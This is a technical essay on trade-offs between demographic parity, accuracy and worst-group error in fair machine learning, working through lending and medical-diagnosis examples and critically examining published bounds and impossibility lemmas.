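Demographic parity and accuracy can conflict even when every label is right. The argument here assumes correct records and a model that will serve the same population it was trained on. A bank that could foresee every repayment would approve exactly the people who will repay. If 50 percent of one group and 20 percent of another will repay, the bank would approve the two groups at those different rates and so violate demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues count this against the criterion, since a predictor that matches the actual outcomes "can hardly be considered discriminatory". The accuracy the bank must give up to satisfy parity depends mostly on the gap between the base rates and on whether the model has access to group membership.

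### A floor under the two groups' errors

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower bound on the errors of any model that satisfies demographic parity. Write p_a and p_b for the base rates of two groups, and let the group risks be error rates. Then:

R_a(h) + R_b(h) ≥ |p_a − p_b|

The proof is short. Within a group, the approval rate can differ from the base rate only because of mistakes. Each wrongly approved person adds one approval and each wrongly refused person removes one, so the difference between the two rates equals the share of the group wrongly approved minus the share wrongly refused. The group's error rate is the sum of those shares, which is at least as large as the difference between them:

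|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − p_a| ≤ R_a(h)

Under demographic parity, both groups have the same approval rate, r. The distance between the base rates is at most the distance from p_a to r plus the distance from r to p_b:

|p_a − p_b| ≤ |p_a − r| + |r − p_b| ≤ R_a(h) + R_b(h)

Under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least |p_a − p_b|, the difference in their base rates, so the worst-group error is at least half that difference.

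The proof doesn't depend on the type of model or the amount of data, and it also covers fair representation learning, which produces parity. Zhao and Gordon use an extreme case to show that the bound is tight. In lending terms, everyone in one group repays and nobody in the other does. A bank that approves everybody satisfies parity and has error rates of 0 in the first group and 1 in the second, which add up to exactly the difference in base rates.

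If the approval rates may differ by up to d, the floor drops to |p_a − p_b| − d by the same argument.

The bound limits how low the errors can go under parity, but it doesn't measure how much parity adds to them. In the earlier example with base rates of 60 and 40 percent, worst-group error under parity must be at least 10 percent, but Model 1 already had an error of 10 percent without satisfying parity. In the Adult income data, men's and women's base rates differ by 19.7 percentage points, so under parity the two error rates must add up to at least 19.7 percent. Zhao and Gordon's neural network had errors adding up to 27.5 percent before they applied any parity penalty. The bound is most informative when labels are easy to predict, because then a model without the constraint could have errors close to zero.

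Parity can increase error even when base rates are equal, although the lower bound on error is then zero. Suppose 40 percent of each group would repay, and the bank can tell exactly who they are from applicants' files in group a, but the files in group b contain no information about repayment. The most accurate policy approves the 40 percent of group a who will repay and refuses everyone in group b, so the error rate is 0 in group a and 40 percent in group b. To reach parity, the bank has to refuse creditworthy people in group a or approve people at random in group b, and either change raises its average error.

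### A worked case with perfect information

Suppose the base rates are 0.5 in group a and 0.2 in group b, and one feature reveals exactly who will repay. The minimax model approves the repayers and has zero error in both groups. If the bank also knows each applicant's group, it can reach parity by refusing some repayers in group a, approving some defaulters in group b, or both. The table gives the lowest possible errors for three approval rates shared by both groups, assuming group a makes up 80 percent of applicants.

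| Common approval rate | Error, group a | Error, group b | Worst-group error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The lowest worst-group error possible under parity is 0.15, half the difference in base rates, and it requires an approval rate of 0.35 in both groups. Of every 100 people in each group, the bank turns away 15 of the 50 in group a who would repay and lends to 15 of the 80 in group b who will default. The looser 80 percent rule allows approval rates of about 0.39 in group a and 0.31 in group b, which lowers the error to 0.11 in both groups.

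The most accurate parity model uses a rate of 0.50 instead. Its average error is only 0.06, but all of that error comes from the minority, which has an error of 0.30. Zhao and Gordon warn that average error can be small even when a minority's error is large. Their bound, unlike average error, treats both groups equally. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) gives the corresponding lower bound on average error when a model predicts a number. It is the smaller group's share of the population multiplied by the distance between the two groups' label distributions. Here it is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, which equals the average error in the last row.

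These figures depend on the model receiving the group as an input. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) studies this kind of classifier, which minimises its error while keeping the gap in approval rates below a chosen limit. Law or policy may forbid using the group, and *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) covers models that are not allowed to use it.

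In the example, such a restriction greatly reduces accuracy. A model that uses only the revealing feature has to approve repayers at the same rate in both groups, and the same is true for defaulters. Since repayers are more common in group a, the two groups' approval rates can match only if the model approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate. The feature is then useless, and the error in group a is 0.50 whatever the approval rate.

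Parity also changes how the bank treats individuals. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues, 2019) starts from the principle that people with the same probability of an outcome should get the same decision. It defines the degree of infra-marginality as how often a classifier departs from a single threshold on that probability. In the worked case every probability is 0 or 1, so the measure equals the average error, which is 0.15 at a rate of 0.35 and 0.06 at a rate of 0.50. The paper also notes that parity between racial groups may disadvantage women of the advantaged race, because the constraint doesn't control who within a group is made worse off. The measure requires the true outcome probabilities, which a bank doesn't have if it observes repayment only for approved applicants.

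### The pull towards the majority

The most accurate parity model in the example has a common rate of 0.5, which is the majority's base rate. Raising the common rate by one point between 0.2 and 0.5 removes one point of error from group a and adds one point to group b. Because group a makes up 80 percent of the population, this lowers average error by 0.6 points (0.8 minus 0.2), so average error is lowest at 0.5. If the groups were the same size, every rate between 0.2 and 0.5 would give the same average error.

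In *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*, Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024) prove that this happens whenever one group makes up more than half the data, the inputs and the group together determine the label, and the model can be any function of them. Under exact parity, the model with the lowest average error predicts positives in every group at the majority's base rate. If the training method allows a small departure from parity, ε, every group's rate of positive predictions stays within (1/2 + 1/(4δ))ε of the majority's base rate, where 1/2 + δ is the majority's share. The multiplier is about 1.3 for an 80 percent majority and 5.5 for a 55 percent majority, so the guarantee is much weaker when the groups are close in size.

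"Majority" here means the group with the most data, whether or not it is the advantaged one. If group b made up 80 percent of the applicants, the common rate would be 0.2, and the bank would turn away 30 of the 50 repayers in every 100 people from group a.

Lei and colleagues tested the effect on datasets that they resampled so that one group made up 80 percent. In COMPAS, the reoffending data, that group was non-white defendants. An ordinary neural network predicted that 54.0 percent of non-white and 25.3 percent of white defendants would reoffend. Adding a parity penalty doubled the rate for white defendants to 51.0 percent and hardly changed the rate for non-white defendants, which was 53.7 percent. Overall accuracy fell only from 68.0 to 66.8 percent.

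The effect was even stronger on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The model predicted gender, and the groups were blond people (the majority) and everyone else. With a parity penalty, the model classified 98.8 percent of the non-blond people as female, up from 57.3 percent without it.

On Adult, where men were the majority, the rates shifted in the direction that advocates of parity would want. The share of women predicted to have a high income rose from 7.7 to 22.7 percent, while the men's share fell from 26.0 to 25.0 percent.

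In another test on Adult, four organisations trained one model together without pooling their data. Women made up 80 percent of the people in the first organisation's data and 20 percent in the other three. A parity penalty lowered accuracy from 82.5 to 74.8 percent for the first organisation, but only from 90.3 to 89.9 percent for the others. The first organisation would have reached 79.0 percent by training a parity model alone.

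As a remedy, Lei and colleagues train against the worst mix of groups within some distance of the observed mix, while keeping the parity penalty. On COMPAS, this moved the predicted reoffending rates to about 38 percent in both groups, close to the midpoint of the two original rates. In the bank example, guarding against every possible mix means minimising worst-group error under parity, which gives the midpoint rate of 0.35. The remedy also raised the first organisation's accuracy to 79.3 percent, slightly above what it could achieve alone.

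The proofs cover fewer cases than the experiments. For other common parity penalties, such as mutual information, Lei and colleagues can bound only the average departure across groups, so a small group's rate may stay far from the majority's. When the inputs don't fully determine the label, their proof needs a further condition that they could not check on these datasets. The results do not extend to equalized odds.

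### Average error, worst-group error and everyone's error

The claim that demographic parity reduces accuracy may mean that it raises the average error, the error for the worst-served group, or the error for every group. The evidence for these three claims differs a good deal.

Requiring demographic parity can only remove models from consideration, so it can't lower the average error below that of the most accurate available model. It raises the average error unless one of the most accurate models already satisfies parity.

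The effect of parity on worst-group error depends on which model it is compared with. By definition, no parity model has a lower worst-group error than the minimax model. The difference was 15 percentage points in the worked case, but it can be zero. In the example with equal base rates and uninformative files, a bank that refuses everybody satisfies parity and has the same worst-group error as the minimax model, 40 percent, although group a's error rises from 0 to 40 percent.

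Demographic parity can raise or lower worst-group error compared with ordinary training. The effect is clear-cut only when the model takes group membership as an input, can represent any rule and has unlimited data. In that case, ordinary training already gives each group its best rule (the utopia point of the minimax Pareto framework), so parity can't reduce any group's error.

The strongest claim, that every group's error rises, is false in general. In the worked case, the majority's error does not rise at a common rate of 0.50. But the claim can be true of particular models. In Zhao and Gordon's Adult experiment, the reported sums and gaps imply that the strongest penalty raised the error from about 19.5 to 23.6 percent for men and from 8.0 to 12.4 percent for women. Biswas and colleagues also note that group-fair algorithms can make worse predictions for every group, for example when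 trying to equalise false positive rates raises both groups' rates.

### How parity can help the worst-served group

Parity can improve on ordinary training when the groups have to share a rule that suits only one of them. Liang, Lu and Mu (2023), in *Algorithm Design*, suggest that frequent changes of address could create this problem in lending. They might signal creditworthiness among high-income borrowers, who move for better jobs, and a lack of it among low-income borrowers, who move because of evictions.

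In an invented example, the model's only input is x, which is 1 if an applicant has moved often and 0 otherwise. High-income applicants make up 90 percent of the data and repay exactly when x = 1, so Y = x. The low-income minority repays exactly when x = 0, so Y = 1 − x. Since x = 1 for 60 percent of high-income applicants and 20 percent of low-income applicants, the base rates of repayment are 0.6 and 0.8.

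| Model | Rule | Majority error | Minority error | Average error | Approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Approve if x = 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 60%, 20% |
| Best parity model | Approve everyone | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 100%, 100% |
| Minimax | Approve if x = 1, and 5/6 of those with x = 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 93%, 87% |

Ordinary training fits the majority perfectly and gets every minority applicant wrong. A parity model has to approve people with x = 1 and x = 0 equally often, because x = 1 is more common in the majority and favoring either value would give the two groups different approval rates. The best such model approves everyone, which lowers the worst-group error from 1.0 to 0.4.

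The minimax optimum is a worst-group error of 1/3, so parity achieves most of the possible reduction. To reach 1/3, the bank has to make some decisions at random. If it can use only fixed rules, it has four options: approve when x = 1, approve when x = 0, approve everyone or refuse everyone. Approving everyone has the lowest worst-group error of the four, so the parity model is also the minimax model.

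Few banks would want that model, and the improvement is partly luck. Parity helps here by stopping the bank from using a feature that gives wrong predictions for the minority, but it does so only because the feature is more common in one group. If 60 percent of the minority also had x = 1, the ordinary model would approve 60 percent of each group, which satisfies parity, and still get every minority applicant wrong.

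If the model can use group membership, it can apply the right rule to each group and make no errors, approving 60 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other. Imposing parity on that model would raise its worst-group error from zero to at least 0.1.

### When more equal errors mean higher errors

A higher error rate might be acceptable if parity made the two groups' errors more equal. Zhao and Gordon prove an upper bound on the difference between those errors. The bound is the sum of three terms: how noisy the labels are in both groups, how much the groups' features differ, and how often the best rules for the two groups disagree. Removing group information from the features shrinks the second term, so if the labels are also nearly noiseless and the best rules agree, the errors must be close. In practice the gain may be small. On the Adult dataset, the gap between men's and women's errors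 was 11.5 points without a penalty, 10.6 under moderate penalties and 11.2 under the strongest.

Liang and colleagues ask when a developer must accept higher errors for both groups to make the errors more equal. They find the best model for each group and check which group has the lower error under it. If each group has the lower error under its own best model, the inputs are group-balanced. If one group has the lower error under both models, the inputs are group-skewed, which can happen when the data are more accurate for one group. The address example is group-balanced because each group's best rule gives that group zero error and the other group an error of 1.

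Their example of skewed inputs uses a binary score. Half of each group has the high score, and half has a positive label. The score matches the label for 3/4 of the red group and 2/3 of the blue group, so following it gives errors of 1/4 and 1/3. Any other rule that uses only the score is worse for both groups, and the errors become equal only when the rule ignores the score, which raises both to 1/2.

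Liang and colleagues show that, apart from borderline cases, whether inputs are group-balanced or group-skewed determines whether raising both groups' errors to narrow the gap between them can be justified. With group-balanced inputs, it never is, because the developer can always find a model that is better for both groups and no less equal. With group-skewed inputs, someone who cares enough about equality may reasonably choose such a change. This remains the central result in the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

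When the inputs reveal the group, the developer can narrow the gap by levelling down, which means raising only the better-off group's error. When the inputs don't reveal the group, and knowing it wouldn't help predict the label any better than the inputs alone, narrowing the gap raises both groups' errors.

Equal approval rates can behave quite differently from the equal errors discussed so far. In the binary-score example, following the score gives a positive prediction to half of each group. The model can therefore satisfy demographic parity without losing accuracy, but to equalize errors it must ignore its only useful input.

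*No-Free-Fairness* puts a figure on the cost of equal risks for any non-negative loss. Let R_b* be the lowest risk achievable for group b, and let ε be everyone else's risk divided by group b's. When ε is at most 1, the average risk R(h) satisfies:

R(h) ≥ ε R_b*

Suppose a hospital can't get the error below 20 percent for a group that makes up a tenth of its patients, but can reach 2 percent for the others. Its best average error is 3.8 percent. If it requires equal errors, ε is 1 and the average is at least 20 percent. If it lets the harder group have twice the error of the others, the average is at least 10 percent. The same inequality holds when the minimum error is due to a model that is too simple for one group, though a better model can then lower the bound.

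Another theorem in *No-Free-Fairness* concerns finite data. Even if a perfect rule exists, for any learning algorithm there is some population on which the expected ratio of the two groups' risks is at least 1/4. This doesn't prove that limited data make disparity unavoidable, as the paper claims, because a ratio of 1, which means equal risks, also satisfies the bound. The proof shows that an algorithm can't learn a sufficiently complicated group from a small sample. A gap in risk appears if the algorithm does learn the other group, whose labels in the proof are all the same. The paper's claim that strict fairness may require exponentially more data has a similar weakness, because the underlying limit on accuracy applies to every algorithm, fair or not.

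The inequality for equal risks does not constrain demographic parity. The theorem requires that even the best rule has a positive loss, but the loss that *No-Free-Fairness* uses for parity is nonzero only for positive predictions. If a bank refuses everybody, its rule therefore has zero loss and satisfies parity.

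## The impossibility result under dataset bias

Zhao and Gordon proved a lower bound that depends on a difference in base rates. Jones and colleagues aimed for a more general result, covering every dataset in which group information helps predict the label, for whatever reason. Unlike the earlier bound, their result does not quantify the loss.

The models studied here work in two stages. The first turns the inputs into a list of internal features, called a representation, and the second computes a prediction from it. Fair representation learning often removes group information through adversarial training, in which a separate model is trained to predict the group from the representation while the main model is trained to prevent this. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, explain that this leads to demographic parity because, if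 the representation has the same distribution in every group, so do the decisions computed from it.

### Two kinds of features

Jones and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies skin lesions, with groups defined by self-reported race. Z is the patient's true condition, which can't be observed directly, and the label Y is the recorded diagnosis, which may be wrong. They split the inputs X into X_Z, the features that the condition causes, and X_A, the features that the patient's group causes. X_Z might be the pixels that show the lesion, and X_A the pigmentation of the skin. The split is theoretical, so the model receives the whole image and nobody has to mark which pixels belong to which part.

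They call a distribution unbiased when X_A adds nothing to predicting the label beyond what X_Z already provides:

P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z)

In the lesion example, this means that for a model that already has the lesion as input, the surrounding pigmentation does not improve predictions. If the equation does not hold, the data are biased, and the best possible prediction of the recorded labels uses pigmentation.

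*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes dataset bias from algorithmic bias, which consists of errors that an imperfect model introduces. A model with no error on its training data would still reproduce the dataset bias. Dataset bias in this sense doesn't imply that anyone acted unfairly.

### Three mechanisms

X_A always reveals something about the group. It therefore helps to predict the label if the group is linked to how the disease looks, how common it is or how doctors record it. Jones and colleagues call these disparities in presentation, prevalence and annotation. *No Fair Lunch* gives an unfair and a legitimate medical example of each:

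| Mechanism | What differs between groups | Unfair example | Legitimate example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | How the condition appears, P(X_Z given Z and A) | Referral policies differ by region, so patients have ultrasound scans at different stages of a disease | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their tissue density differs |
| Prevalence | How common the condition is, P(Z given A) | Racial groups have unequal access to dermatology clinics, which distorts the disease rates in clinic data | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people |
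| Annotation | How the condition is recorded, P(Y given Z and A) | A language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and makes more mistakes in some languages | Doctors take age into account when they diagnose osteoporosis |

In the ultrasound example, the same structure on a scan can point to different diagnoses in different regions. Traces of the local scanner show which region the scan came from, so the model can use them to interpret the structure. With a prevalence disparity, an ambiguous finding is more likely to mean disease in the group where the disease is more common. With an annotation disparity, patients from different groups with the same disease features get different labels, and the model predicts those labels better if it can tell the groups apart.

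The link need not be directly causal. In the dermatology example, race may have no effect on the disease, but the dataset contains only people who reached a clinic, and this selection creates the association.

One task can also have all three disparities. Jones and colleagues describe a model that detects disease from chest X-rays, with men and women as the groups. A larger share of the men than of the women in the data may be sick, one sex may be diagnosed later and so show more severe disease, and hospitals may label the two sexes under different policies.

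### How well the inputs reveal the group

Whether a model can exploit these differences depends on how clearly X_A shows the group. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, call this subgroup separability. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, explain it with a standard identity, which writes the best prediction as a weighted average over groups:

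p(y | x) = Σ_a p(y | x, a) p(a | x)

The first factor is the right prediction for a member of group a with inputs x, and the second is the probability that someone with those inputs belongs to group a. Suppose a finding on a scan means an 80 percent chance of disease in one group and a 31 percent chance in another. If the scan reveals the group, p(a | x) is close to 1 for the patient's own group, so the model can give each patient the right figure. If it doesn't, the model gives everyone with that finding the same figure, between the two.

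To measure separability, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker trained image classifiers to predict group membership. They scored each classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Across eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, the scores ranged from 0.642 to 0.986. Classifiers predicted sex, age and race from chest X-rays with scores of at least 0.92, but predicted sex from skin images with a score of only 0.723.

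The lowest score was for predicting sex from retinal images in a dataset called PAPILA, although the textbook chapter *Classification* gives an example of a model that predicts gender from retinal photographs with very high accuracy. PAPILA was the smallest of the datasets, so the classifier may have had too few images to learn the difference. Measured separability depends on the data and the model as well as the type of image.

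Separability also affects who is harmed by wrong labels. If doctors have underdiagnosed one group and a model can identify that group from the images, it can learn the faulty labelling for that group alone. If it can't identify the group, it learns a single rule from the correct and faulty labels together and applies it to everyone. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), a case study of mammograms, found that separability and group size have distinct effects on fairness under such bias.

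### Effectiveness, harmlessness and the four lemmas

Jones and colleagues require a fair representation to remove group information that unconstrained training would have kept, while keeping everything useful for predicting the label. Let V_fair be the fair representation, V_erm the representation that unconstrained training produces, and I mutual information.

A fair representation is effective if, on the training data:

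I(A; V_erm) > I(A; V_fair) = 0

It is harmless if, on the test data:

I(Y; V_fair) = I(Y; X_Z, X_A)

Effectiveness compares two models on the training distribution, while harmlessness compares one model with the full inputs on the test distribution. Four lemmas connect these properties to dataset bias.

**Lemma 4.2.** If a representation is independent of the group in the training data, it depends only on X_Z. In a one-line proof, Jones and colleagues conclude that such a representation can't use X_A, because X_A is linked to the group by definition.

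**Lemma 4.3.** Unconstrained training produces a representation independent of the group exactly when the training data are unbiased. The proof assumes that a model trained this way uses the features it needs to predict the label and ignores the rest. X_A improves the prediction only when the data are biased, so the model uses it in that case and ignores it otherwise.

**Lemma 4.6.** If a fair representation is effective, the training data are biased. A fair representation is effective only if the unconstrained representation contains group information, and by Lemma 4.3 this happens only when the data are biased.

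**Lemma 4.7.** If a fair representation is harmless, the test data are unbiased. The proof starts by splitting the information in the inputs into two parts:

I(Y; X_Z, X_A) = I(Y; X_Z) + I(Y; X_A | X_Z)

The last term is what X_A adds once X_Z is known. By Lemma 4.2, the fair representation is computed from X_Z alone. Processing a variable can't add information about the label, so:

I(Y; V_fair) ≤ I(Y; X_Z)

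Harmlessness requires the left side to equal the full information in the inputs. The two can be equal only if the last term of the split is zero, which means X_A adds nothing and the test data are unbiased.

**Proposition 4.8.** A fair representation can't be both effective and harmless if the training and test data have the same distribution. Suppose it were both. Then the training data would be biased by Lemma 4.6 and the test data would be unbiased by Lemma 4.7, which is impossible if they have the same distribution.

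Jones and colleagues call this result "futility". The method removes nothing that ordinary training would have kept when the data are unbiased, and when they are biased it discards information that would have improved predictions on the test set. They conclude that a developer who wants accurate predictions has a reason to use the method only if the training data contain a bias that will be absent where the model is used.

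The proposition uses only the definition of bias and the split of the inputs, so it doesn't depend on the type of model or on the three mechanisms. It therefore also covers data in which the inputs cause the label instead of the other way round.

### What the proofs take for granted

The assumption about ordinary training applies to an ideal model with unlimited data. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model with too little data, or one that fits poorly, may pick up group information it doesn't need. Fair representation learning could then help even on unbiased data, by narrowing the range of rules the model can learn.

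The evidence on how real models behave is mixed. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker found that models trained on biased labels encoded more group information where the images contained more of it. They found no significant association for models trained on the original labels. Parikh and colleagues report that all their unconstrained models encoded group information more strongly than accurate prediction required.

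Lemma 4.3 also requires X_Z to contain no group information whenever the data are unbiased. This holds in the simplest case, where the group has no connection to the disease. It fails for the previous section's bank with perfect information, where one feature predicted repayment exactly and the base rates differed. Group membership doesn't improve that prediction, so the data are unbiased under the definition. But the feature is more common in one group, so a model that uses it carries group information. Removing that information would be effective, contrary to Lemma 4.6, and far from harmless, because parity greatly raised the bank's errors.

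Lemma 4.2 has a more serious gap. X_A alone reveals the group, but a combination of X_A and X_Z may not. Suppose a disease affects half of each group. In group a, sick patients have a dark spot on the scan and healthy patients don't, while the reverse is true in group b. The scan also reveals the group, so a model that uses both the spot and the group can diagnose everybody correctly.

Suppose the representation is the correct diagnosis itself. It is positive for half of each group, so it carries no group information, and it contains all the information about the label. Yet it depends on X_A, because the spot is uninformative about the diagnosis without the group. The data are biased under the definition, and the representation is harmless. It is also effective compared with an unconstrained model that stores the spot and the group separately. This contradicts Proposition 4.8 as stated.

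Few diseases reverse their signs in this way, but the example shows that a model can use group information to build a representation that doesn't contain it. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) describes a more general way to build a representation that satisfies parity. The best classifier on that representation is as accurate as the best parity classifier on the original data.

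A different argument still proves much of the proposition. Suppose the base rates differ between groups and the inputs reveal the group. If a fair representation kept all the inputs' information about the label, then knowing the group as well would not improve the prediction, so people with the same representation would have the same chance of a positive label in every group. Because a fair representation has the same distribution in every group, averaging over it would give every group the same base rate. This contradicts the assumption that the base rates differ, so a fair representation must lose some information about the label.

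Under those conditions, a fair representation always loses information about the label, and showing this doesn't require Lemma 4.2. The argument covers prevalence disparities and annotation disparities that make the recorded base rates differ. It doesn't cover presentation disparities with equal base rates, as in the dark spot example.

### From lost information to the worst-served group

Jones and colleagues suggest that Lemma 4.7 "may be seen as a general impossibility result", on the grounds that it implies parity metrics are not aligned with minimax fairness under dataset bias. This claim is much stronger than the lemma. The lemma concerns information about the label across the whole population, but minimax fairness depends only on the risk of the worst-served group. The lemma doesn't measure how much information is lost, as Jones and colleagues note, or identify which group loses it.

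A diagnostic test shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the test is right for 80 percent of both sick and healthy people. Groups a and b are the same size, but half of group a has the disease and only a tenth of group b does. The patient's scan reveals their group. Here the test result is X_Z and the group information in the scan is X_A.

Out of 100 people in group a, 50 test positive, and 40 of those are sick. Out of 100 people in group b, 26 test positive, and only 8 of those are sick. A positive result therefore means an 80 percent chance of disease in group a and a 31 percent chance in group b. The table shows four ways to use this information, with risk measured as the error rate.

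| Model | Positive predictions (a, b) | Error, group a | Error, group b | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 50%, 0% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Test result alone | 50%, 26% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Parity, test result alone | 0%, 0% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Parity, group-specific rules | 35%, 35% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The unconstrained model follows the test in group a. In group b it predicts that everyone is healthy, because most positive results there are false alarms. This policy minimises the number of errors, but no hospital would accept it if a missed disease did much more harm than a false alarm.

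If the model ignores the group and follows the test for everybody, it loses information. The test and the group together carry 0.34 bits about the disease, while the test alone carries 0.24 (one bit settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question). This is the kind of loss that Lemma 4.7 describes. All the added errors fall on group b, whose error rate doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, and the worst-group error does not change.

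The result depends partly on the loss and on how the model is trained. Suppose the hospital evaluates the model's predicted probabilities with the Brier score. A model trained in the ordinary way on the test result alone predicts a 63 percent chance of disease for everyone with a positive result. This estimate is wrong for both groups, and group a's risk rises from 0.32 to 0.36. But a minimax model using the test alone could predict 80 percent after a positive result and 20 percent after a negative one. Both groups would then have a risk of 0.32, so the worst-group risk would again stay at its minimum.

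However, using the test alone does not produce parity. The disease is more common in group a, so positive results are too, and the test result carries information about the group. A policy that uses only the test can equalize rates only by flagging people equally often whether they test positive or negative, which makes the test useless. The best such policy predicts that everyone is healthy, which raises the error in group a to 0.50.

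A representation can therefore depend on X_Z alone and still be unfair, so Lemma 4.2 gives at most a necessary condition. In this example, removing the group information in X_Z does more damage than discarding X_A. Dropping X_A loses 0.10 bits and leaves the worst-group error at 0.20. Making the remaining representation independent of the group removes the other 0.24 bits and raises that error to 0.50. The proof of Lemma 4.7 accounts only for the loss of X_A.

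A parity model can do better if it applies a different rule to each group. At the best common rate, the hospital flags about 35 people per 100 in each group. In group a, it flags 35 of the 50 people who tested positive. In group b, it flags all 26 who tested positive and another 9 who tested negative. The error rate is about 0.29 in both groups, well above 0.20, the minimum that Zhao and Gordon's bound allows for the worst-served group.

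This model's prediction is independent of the group, but the model has to know the group to produce it, so the condition in Lemma 4.2 isn't strictly necessary either. The model always flags a person with a positive test in group b, but does so only seven times out of ten in group a. Parikh and colleagues warn that enforcing this kind of invariance can require a model to treat similar patients from different groups differently.

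They also distinguish it from class-conditional invariance, which requires the representation to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same label. Class-conditional invariance leads to equalized odds. The test result alone satisfies this invariance, because the test is equally accurate for the sick and the healthy in both groups. In this example, equalized odds, unlike demographic parity, is compatible with the lowest possible worst-group error, but it still makes group b worse off without helping group a.

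Lemma 4.7 doesn't by itself establish the claim about parity metrics, because it concerns representations, while parity constrains decisions. A hospital could keep a representation full of group information and then set a different threshold for each group so that decision rates match. The lemma doesn't apply to that model because its representation isn't fair, so any harm to the worst-served group has to come from the equal rates themselves.

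### When the stronger reading holds

Jones and colleagues' interpretation is much more secure when the inputs reveal the group. With enough data, unconstrained training then reaches the utopia point of the minimax Pareto framework, where imposing parity can only leave each group's risk unchanged or raise it. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, point out that when the groups are highly separable, the best model for the whole population is close to the best model for each group, whatever caused the differences between the groups. In their simulations, adding the group as an input generally improved predictions, except when the groups were separable or the label didn't depend on the group once the inputs were known.

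This covers the diagnostic test, where the scan reveals the group and the best parity model raises the two groups' errors from 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.29 each.

The previous section showed that parity can leave the worst-group risk unchanged when base rates are equal. This can also happen when they differ, even if the inputs reveal the group. Suppose half of group a has a disease, and the test is right for 60 percent of both the sick and the healthy. In group b, 40 percent have the disease and the test is perfect. The unconstrained model follows the test in both groups, so its error is 0.40 in group a and 0 in group b. It flags 50 percent of group a and 40 percent of group b.

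To reach parity, the hospital can flag another 10 people per 100 in group b, all of them healthy. The error is then 0.40 in group a and 0.10 in group b. Group b is worse off and group a has gained nothing, so the parity model is not Pareto optimal. But its worst-group error is still the lowest possible, so it satisfies minimax fairness without the Pareto condition. Parikh and colleagues make the related point that all the harm from parity may fall on one group. If that group was already well served, the minimax criterion may not reflect that harm.

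At the utopia point, parity therefore conflicts with minimax fairness only if it forces the worst-served group away from its best rule or raises another group's risk above the worst-served group's. In the diagnostic test, parity has to do one or the other. If group a keeps its best rule, which flags 50 percent of its members, the hospital must also flag half of group b, and group b's error rises to about 0.43.

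If the inputs don't reveal the group, even the weaker claim fails. In the earlier lending example about changes of address, the worst-group error under parity was less than half that under ordinary training. So when training and test data match, whether parity can help the worst-served group depends on separability.

Jones and colleagues write that their theory makes it unsurprising that fair representation methods worsened performance for every group in several earlier benchmarks. However, Lemma 4.7 predicts only an overall loss of information. High separability would explain why no group gained, but losses in every group need another explanation, such as imperfect training or the removal of useful disease features along with the group information. Their own experiments suggest that useful features were removed, because the method they tested did the most damage where separability was low.

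### Legitimate differences and a different target

The definition of bias covers both injustices and facts about a disease. If older people are more likely to have Alzheimer's disease and brain scans leave some doubt about the diagnosis, signs of age on a scan help predict the disease, and the data count as biased. Jones and colleagues assume for their analysis that such differences are spurious and need correction, but they acknowledge that real ones may be legitimate and leave that judgement to experts in the field.

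*No Fair Lunch* uses Alzheimer's disease to argue against removing age information. The link between age and disease will still hold when doctors use the model, so a model that can't use age will make worse predictions. If the model can't infer a patient's age from the scan, the hospital may even need to supply it.

For unfair differences, *No Fair Lunch* recommends metrics such as demographic parity, because accuracy on biased data may be misleading. This is compatible with the later statement that parity and minimax fairness are not aligned under dataset bias, because the two concern different test data. The recommendation concerns a target distribution from which the unfair difference has disappeared, whereas Lemma 4.7 implies a loss only when the bias is still present in the test data.

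In the diagnostic test example, suppose half of group b is actually sick, but the recorded figure is 10 percent because most of its sick members never reached a clinic. The trained models and the accuracy of the test are unchanged. The table compares the models' errors in this case and the original one.

| Model | Errors (a, b) if 10% of group b is sick | Errors (a, b) if 50% of group b is sick |
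|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.50 |
| Test result alone | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.20 |
| Parity, test result alone | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Parity, group-specific rules | 0.29, 0.29 | 0.29, 0.24 |

The unconstrained model now misses every sick person in group b. The parity model with group-specific rules has a lower worst-group error, 0.29 compared with 0.50, although the model that follows the test does even better. The other parity model is useless for both groups. An unbiased target makes a harmless fair representation possible but doesn't guarantee that training will produce one.

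The surviving parity model no longer satisfies parity either. It flags 35 percent of group a but 56 percent of group b, because more people in group b now test positive. Parikh and colleagues prove that any representation that is independent of the group overall can lose that independence if the disease becomes more or less common in one group. Class-conditional invariance still holds after such a change as long as the disease looks the same as before within each group.

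## When the labels themselves are biased

A developer normally tests a model on the same kind of labels used to train it. If those labels are wrong for one group, the test labels contain the same errors, and comparing a parity model with a minimax model can lead the developer to choose the wrong one. The developer may not be able to detect this from the data.

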